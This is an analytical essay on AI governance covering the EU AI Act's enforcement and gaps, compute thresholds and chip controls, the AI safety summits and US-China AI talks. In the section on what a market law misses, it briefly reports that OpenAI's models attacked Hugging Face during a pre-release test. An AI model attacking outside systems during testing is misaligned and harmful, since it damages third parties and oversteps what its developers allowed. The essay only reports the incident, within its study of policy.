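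Docker replied that auditors would first need research on evaluations to get their metrics. Brakel agreed that the research was valuable, but said that somebody also needs the power to make companies meet the standard and punish those that don't, and an evaluator without official status doesn't have it.

The Act doesn't require the routine audits he wanted. Developers test their own models and report the results, and the Centre for Future Generations calls the lack of mandatory third-party checks a loophole. The code of practice also asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

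The Commission does have strong powers to inspect a model when it decides to. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand as much access to a model's weights and source code as the developer's own staff have, and require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. It can appoint outside experts after checking, among other things, their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. These powers meet Brakel's demand for status and punishment, but a developer may never face such an inspection, whereas an auditor checks a company's accounts every year.

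### What a market law misses

Brakel accepted the Act's exemption for military AI because NATO members were too divided to agree on rules. He was unhappy that the Act covers only AI that companies sell or put into use inside the EU, a gap that remains in the final law. He said a Slovak company could export surveillance technology to Uganda without following any of the Act's rules.

The same focus on the market became a problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the case was legally murky because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Developers must still assess systemic risks that arise while they are building a model. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained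 that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

### Is it better to legislate early?

Docker raised several objections with Brakel, first that law is too slow for AI. Brakel conceded that a catastrophe might come before the rules did, but thought this was an irrational reason to stop working on them. He said that when he joined FLI, many people in AI safety wanted to do research first and call the government once systems had become terribly dangerous. This frustrated him because governments need years to deliberate, set up departments and hire experts.

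The Act's history supports his point about how long this takes. The duties on new general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but older models have until 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not impose penalties before 2 August 2026 (Stieffatre, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). Fines therefore became possible more than five years after the Act was proposed in 2021. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

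It is less clear that passing a law early builds the capacity to enforce it. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit a few days before its powers began. Only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. In the autumn Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

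Docker also asked whether governments were rushing to regulate before they understood the risks. Brakel answered that rules for the riskiest general systems would not affect most of AI's benefits, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. His answer holds only if narrow systems like AlphaFold can provide most of what people want from AI, and one success in biology doesn't show that they can.

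Brakel was "somewhat" concerned that big AI companies want regulation in order to shut out competitors. He compared AI with medicine, where society accepts a more concentrated industry so that people can no longer sell their grandmother's potion as a cure. The comparison supports stricter rules than the EU adopted, since a drug needs approval before anyone can sell it and a general-purpose model doesn't. The Act limits the danger of regulatory capture by reserving its heaviest duties for the developers of the most capable models.

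They disagreed mainly about whether too little or too much regulation is easier to undo. Brakel said that too little is hard to correct, because a second AI law would have none of the attention and momentum of the first. He said governments could roll back rules that turned out to be too strict, even if it took decades. Docker doubted that they would, since rules tend to stay in place after they stop being useful. Brakel conceded this but said that a substantial risk of extinction would justify some delay in AI's benefits.

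His reply is an argument about expected costs. If *p* is the chance that a rule is needed, *H* the harm it would then prevent, and *D* the benefits lost if it turns out to be needless, early legislation pays when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

At a 1% chance, the harm has to be 99 times the lost benefits. Human extinction would easily be that bad, but biased exam-scoring software might not be. So Brakel's answer is a good defence of the duties on the most capable models, but it does little to justify the rest of the Act.

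In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

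Lawmakers therefore delayed rules and added one within two years of the Act's entry into force, which counts against both Brakel and Docker. The delayed rules were not repealed, though. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

### Capacity first, rules later

Two and a half years after Brakel's interview, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI offered a different answer to the problem of timing in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* (2026), released on 7 May. He presented "radical optionality", the idea that governments should build the capacity to act on very advanced AI before they know which rules they will need, and avoid locking in premature ones. The show notes list transparency,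 reporting, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and hiring more technical staff as ways to do this. They also list objections discussed in the episode, including the approach's convenience for industry and the risk that governments misuse their power.

Bullock and Brakel agree that governments have to prepare early. They differ on how much to settle in law at the start, though less than it seems for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers to document, test and report, and lets the Commission inspect models and change the compute threshold without a new law. Bullock could support most of that. The detailed rules for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed, are much further from his approach.

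The worry about convenience is serious, because a company that wants no binding rules could praise optionality and then lobby against every attempt to use it. Still, Britain built capacity without first passing an AI law. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations praised Britain's AI Safety Institute for attracting excellent technical staff, and said the EU's AI Office looked more like a rebranding of existing Commission units. But the AI Office has a legal right to demand access to a model, which Britain did not give its institute.

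## Compute controls and international agreement

The EU can fine a developer that sells to Europeans, but it can't forbid a training run in Texas or Shenzhen. FLI's larger proposals need a limit that governments can verify compliance with before a dangerous model exists, and someone to enforce it in countries that would rather continue development. The podcast guests who took up the problem mostly wanted to limit compute, but they were much less sure who would enforce the limit.

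### Why chips are easier to control than code

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, appeared on two episodes of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* discusses compute, data and algorithms, the three things an AI project needs. *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance*, released on 6 April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, covers three policy options. Governments can monitor compute by finding out who has large numbers of chips. They can restrict it by barring some buyers or limiting what anyone may do with it. They can also subsidise it for work they want more of, such as safety research.

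Heim explained his reasoning in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that June, which Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but an advanced chip is a physical object that several people can't use at once. The chip supply chain also depends on a small number of companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines for making them.

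There were also few large buyers. Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud companies could do much of the monitoring, since most AI labs either rent from them or are cloud companies themselves. They know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it, but they don't see what the customer computes. This is why Netflix is happy to rent from its competitor Amazon. Cloud companies can also cut a customer off, whereas a government has little control over a chip that has already left the country.

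Jaan Tallinn's comparison of AI with uranium, in his Future of Life Institute episode, illustrates a limit of compute controls. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, but the enriched material is much harder to track. Training a frontier model also takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, but the finished model is much harder to track. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, running the model takes far less hardware than training it did.

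Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium because they can help enforce the rules. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he lists features manufacturers could build in. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator renews its licence. He points out that phones already use similar technology to block unapproved software, and calls it generally quite secure.

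Heim was more cautious about this in 2023. He said policymakers love hardware solutions but computer security is terrible, and guessed that someone with $100 million could still buy a way into an iPhone despite years of work on its defences. A government with thousands of chips in its own data centre is a much more capable attacker than a phone thief. Heim preferred to keep chips in well-guarded cloud data centres where customers have no physical access to them, and suggested an international "compute bank" modelled on proposals for nuclear fuel.

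### What a threshold catches

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows where a given model would fall. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | Effect | Does it catch the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Law presumes systemic risk | Yes |
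| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Developer notifies the government | No |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | 10²⁷ | Nobody may train the model | No |

The first two thresholds decide which models get extra attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes such thresholds as a way for laws to identify the models that may be most dangerous. An error matters more in Aguirre's threshold because it is a prohibition, and a cap set too high lets the developer of a dangerous model go ahead. When a threshold that only directs attention misses a dangerous model, regulators can still catch it by other means. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model that falls below its threshold.

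His cap is about 50 times the usual estimate of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Some campaigners want to prohibit anything above 10²⁴, a thousandth of his figure, which would rule out training another model on the scale of GPT-4. The gap reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system may run, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is about 250,000 chips, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier for each. This second limit matters because reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses a lot of compute after training. According to its notes, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) spends ten minutes on whether such models undermine compute governance. They do undermine a rule that counts only training compute. A limit on running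 speed covers them, but someone has to decide when thousands of copies working together count as one system.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* deal with another loophole. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with much less compute. Aguirre would count the compute that went into the large model toward the small model's total. This rule may be hard to enforce, because an inspector who has only the small model may not be able to tell where its training data came from.

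### Better algorithms and the gaming PC

The main objection to compute limits is that they become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. A training run below the threshold can eventually produce a model that once required a run far above it. In the Future of Life Institute interview with Mark Brakel, the objection was that a gaming PC would someday be enough to train a model as capable as GPT-4.

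A rough calculation gives an idea of when. Suppose a good gaming PC manages 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10²⁰ in a month. GPT-4 took some 77,000 times as much. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result threefold every year, which is an assumption, the gap closes in

log(77,000) / log(3) ≈ 10 years,

and sooner if PCs get faster. That is at the early end of the "decade or two" that Wiblin and Harris gave in 2023 for how long compute governance might remain workable.

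Under the same assumption, after four years a training run at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what had taken 81 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability at the original level, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold, and police many more companies. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may force lower limits or make compute largely irrelevant, and that cheaper hardware will bring ever smaller clusters under the rules.

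Brakel answered that a temporary control is still worth having because it would allow time to write laws and educate policymakers, "even though it's not going to be durable". He also doubted that hardware had to keep developing as it had. ASML used to sell to anyone who could pay, but then became the subject of an agreement between the American, Japanese and Dutch governments.

The arithmetic partly supports Tallinn. If the compute in the largest runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they give twelvefold growth, or slightly more than one of his tenfold steps a year. Once labs reach a fixed cap, only the threefold improvement remains, which is about half a step, so the cap would roughly halve the pace. It might slow progress less than that, because labs that can't add compute would put more effort into algorithms.

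Governments would need all of that time, judging by how long the AI Act took. Brakel's reply is therefore a good reason to start early, but it depends on governments having something better ready when the control stops working. In 2023 Heim suggested that governments and large companies would still have better models than criminals and could use them for defence. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found this more terrifying than reassuring, because the defending systems would have to act too fast for people to follow.

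Some of the worry about home computers may be overdone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that consumer computing power, unlike AI compute, isn't growing exponentially. It concedes that an economic boom could let one actor quietly gather the equivalent of 5 to 10% of all 2026 consumer hardware. It suggests tradable quotas and consumer chips that can't train AI as remedies, which regulators would need only if production looked likely to roughly double.

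### The controls that already exist

The United States already restricts compute, mainly by limiting which chips China may buy. Tallinn thought in 2023 that these export controls made the problem much easier but did not come close to solving it. Heim suggested using them to spread safety rules by letting a country get advanced chips only if it enforced the rules at home. His main practical worry was that AI chips were sold openly and nobody tracked them.

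The US government has kept the controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that it tightened the limits on advanced AI chips just before President Trump met President Xi in November. Yet Dario Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than a year. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, but China is still not far from the frontier after years of them.

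US export controls on chips work against the agreement that FLI wants. Under Aguirre's plan, chips go to countries that accept a common limit. The United States withholds chips from rivals regardless of what they agree to, so China has little reason to think that accepting a limit would get it more chips.

### Brakel at Bletchley

Brakel was delighted when he spoke to Docker on the second morning of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The day before, 28 countries had issued a statement recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the American commerce secretary had announced a US AI Safety Institute. Brakel also thought FLI had got both things it had asked of the British hosts: China's participation, and another summit within six months because the technology was moving so fast. South Korea had agreed to host that summit.

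Speaking before the meetings, Brakel said that until about three days earlier Britain had invited China only for the first day, but that China would now attend the second as well. He considered the second day more important because it was smaller and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would chair it. China signed the declaration on the first day but had no part in the most practical agreement of the second, which was about testing new models. The British chair's statement on that session lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China.

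Brakel was less enthusiastic about "responsible scaling", the policy that several companies were promoting at the summit. Companies that adopt it keep building larger models but promise to test them and to hold back any that the tests show to be seriously dangerous. Brakel agreed with critics that calling scaling "responsible" doesn't make it safe. He liked that Anthropic's version could help policymakers set rules, provided the verification was independent. But it didn't require companies to register their models or settle who pays if a model causes massive harm. The need to make a profit also limits how careful a company can be when its rivals aren't careful.

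Docker suggested to Brakel that responsible scaling might be the most that was politically possible. Brakel replied that policy was changing too quickly to settle for the lowest common denominator. He said that in February of that year he would have laughed at anyone who predicted a government summit on AI safety with more to follow. The outcome of the next summit, in Seoul, was closer to what Docker had suggested, as 16 companies signed voluntary commitments that closely resembled responsible scaling.

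Brakel wanted global institutions to do three jobs, not necessarily in one place:

- **Joint research and development.** Countries would build advanced AI together under government oversight, somewhat as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. Private rivals might face a hard compute limit, so that they couldn't take greater risks outside the project.
- **A shared understanding of risk.** Many people at Bletchley wanted an equivalent of the UN's climate science panel. Brakel thought that model too slow, and feared that industry would manufacture doubt as it had about the climate.
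- **Enforcement.** He called this the hardest. He would begin with the countries that expose everyone else to the most risk and not wait for all 193 members of the United Nations.

### The summits after Bletchley

| Summit | Dates | Main result | Positions of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety; voluntary company commitments | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
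| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain declined to sign |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | The United States and China both endorsed it |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come | |

The intervals between the summits, starting from Bletchley, are roughly 7, 9, 12 and 16 months. Governments have met less often as AI has advanced, although FLI had asked for a summit every six months because AI was advancing quickly.

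The summits' subject has also changed, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The broader agenda made the declaration easier to sign. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91 endorsers. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and China both endorsed it, which had not happened with the Paris statement. However, its principles are not binding and it contains no concrete commitments.

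Of the goals Brakel listed, the summits have made the most progress on shared understanding. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. On joint research, the summits have produced little beyond a voluntary initiative from New Delhi to pool research capabilities. No summit has produced a binding limit on AI development or a body to enforce one. Brakel warned at the time of Bletchley that "pomp and ceremony" don't create enforcement agencies or hard law, and he left that to later summits to attempt.

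He had also warned against running two or three separate processes side by side, but there are now at least three. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports on the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, a United Nations process that met in Geneva in July 2026. The two leading AI powers have also begun their own talks.

### Washington and Beijing

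In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023), the political scientist discussed why governments might or might not cooperate. The episode covered the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. It also covered a paper Trager was then working on, which proposes that an international body certify whole countries rather than individual companies. Certified countries would refuse AI-related imports from uncertified ones and deny them specialised chips. This would give countries a selfish reason to join, which a summit declaration doesn't.

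Keep the Future Human gives trade a similar role. In Aguirre's plan, the United States first asks companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. It then introduces registration and chip rules. Next, the United States, China and other chip-making countries negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could raise or lower the limit, and members deny high-end hardware to countries that stay out. The plan starts with the riskiest countries, as Brakel wanted, but it can't begin until the United States and China each decide that they don't want superintelligence.

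During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, and that the Chinese text simply uses "AI".

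An incident channel could help if an AI system in one country attacked networks in the other and both sides had to work out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These measures could keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but they would not stop a company from training the system that caused it.

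At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without defining it. The following day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

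Xi's public position fits Tallinn's belief that Beijing would be wary of AI it couldn't control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control in September while Trump resisted curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same contrast in November. China gives up little by taking this position while Washington is refusing, and Xi's statements don't show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors count its chips. Still, it was the American president who publicly rejected global regulation in 2026, even though the usual objection to a compute treaty is that China would never agree to one.
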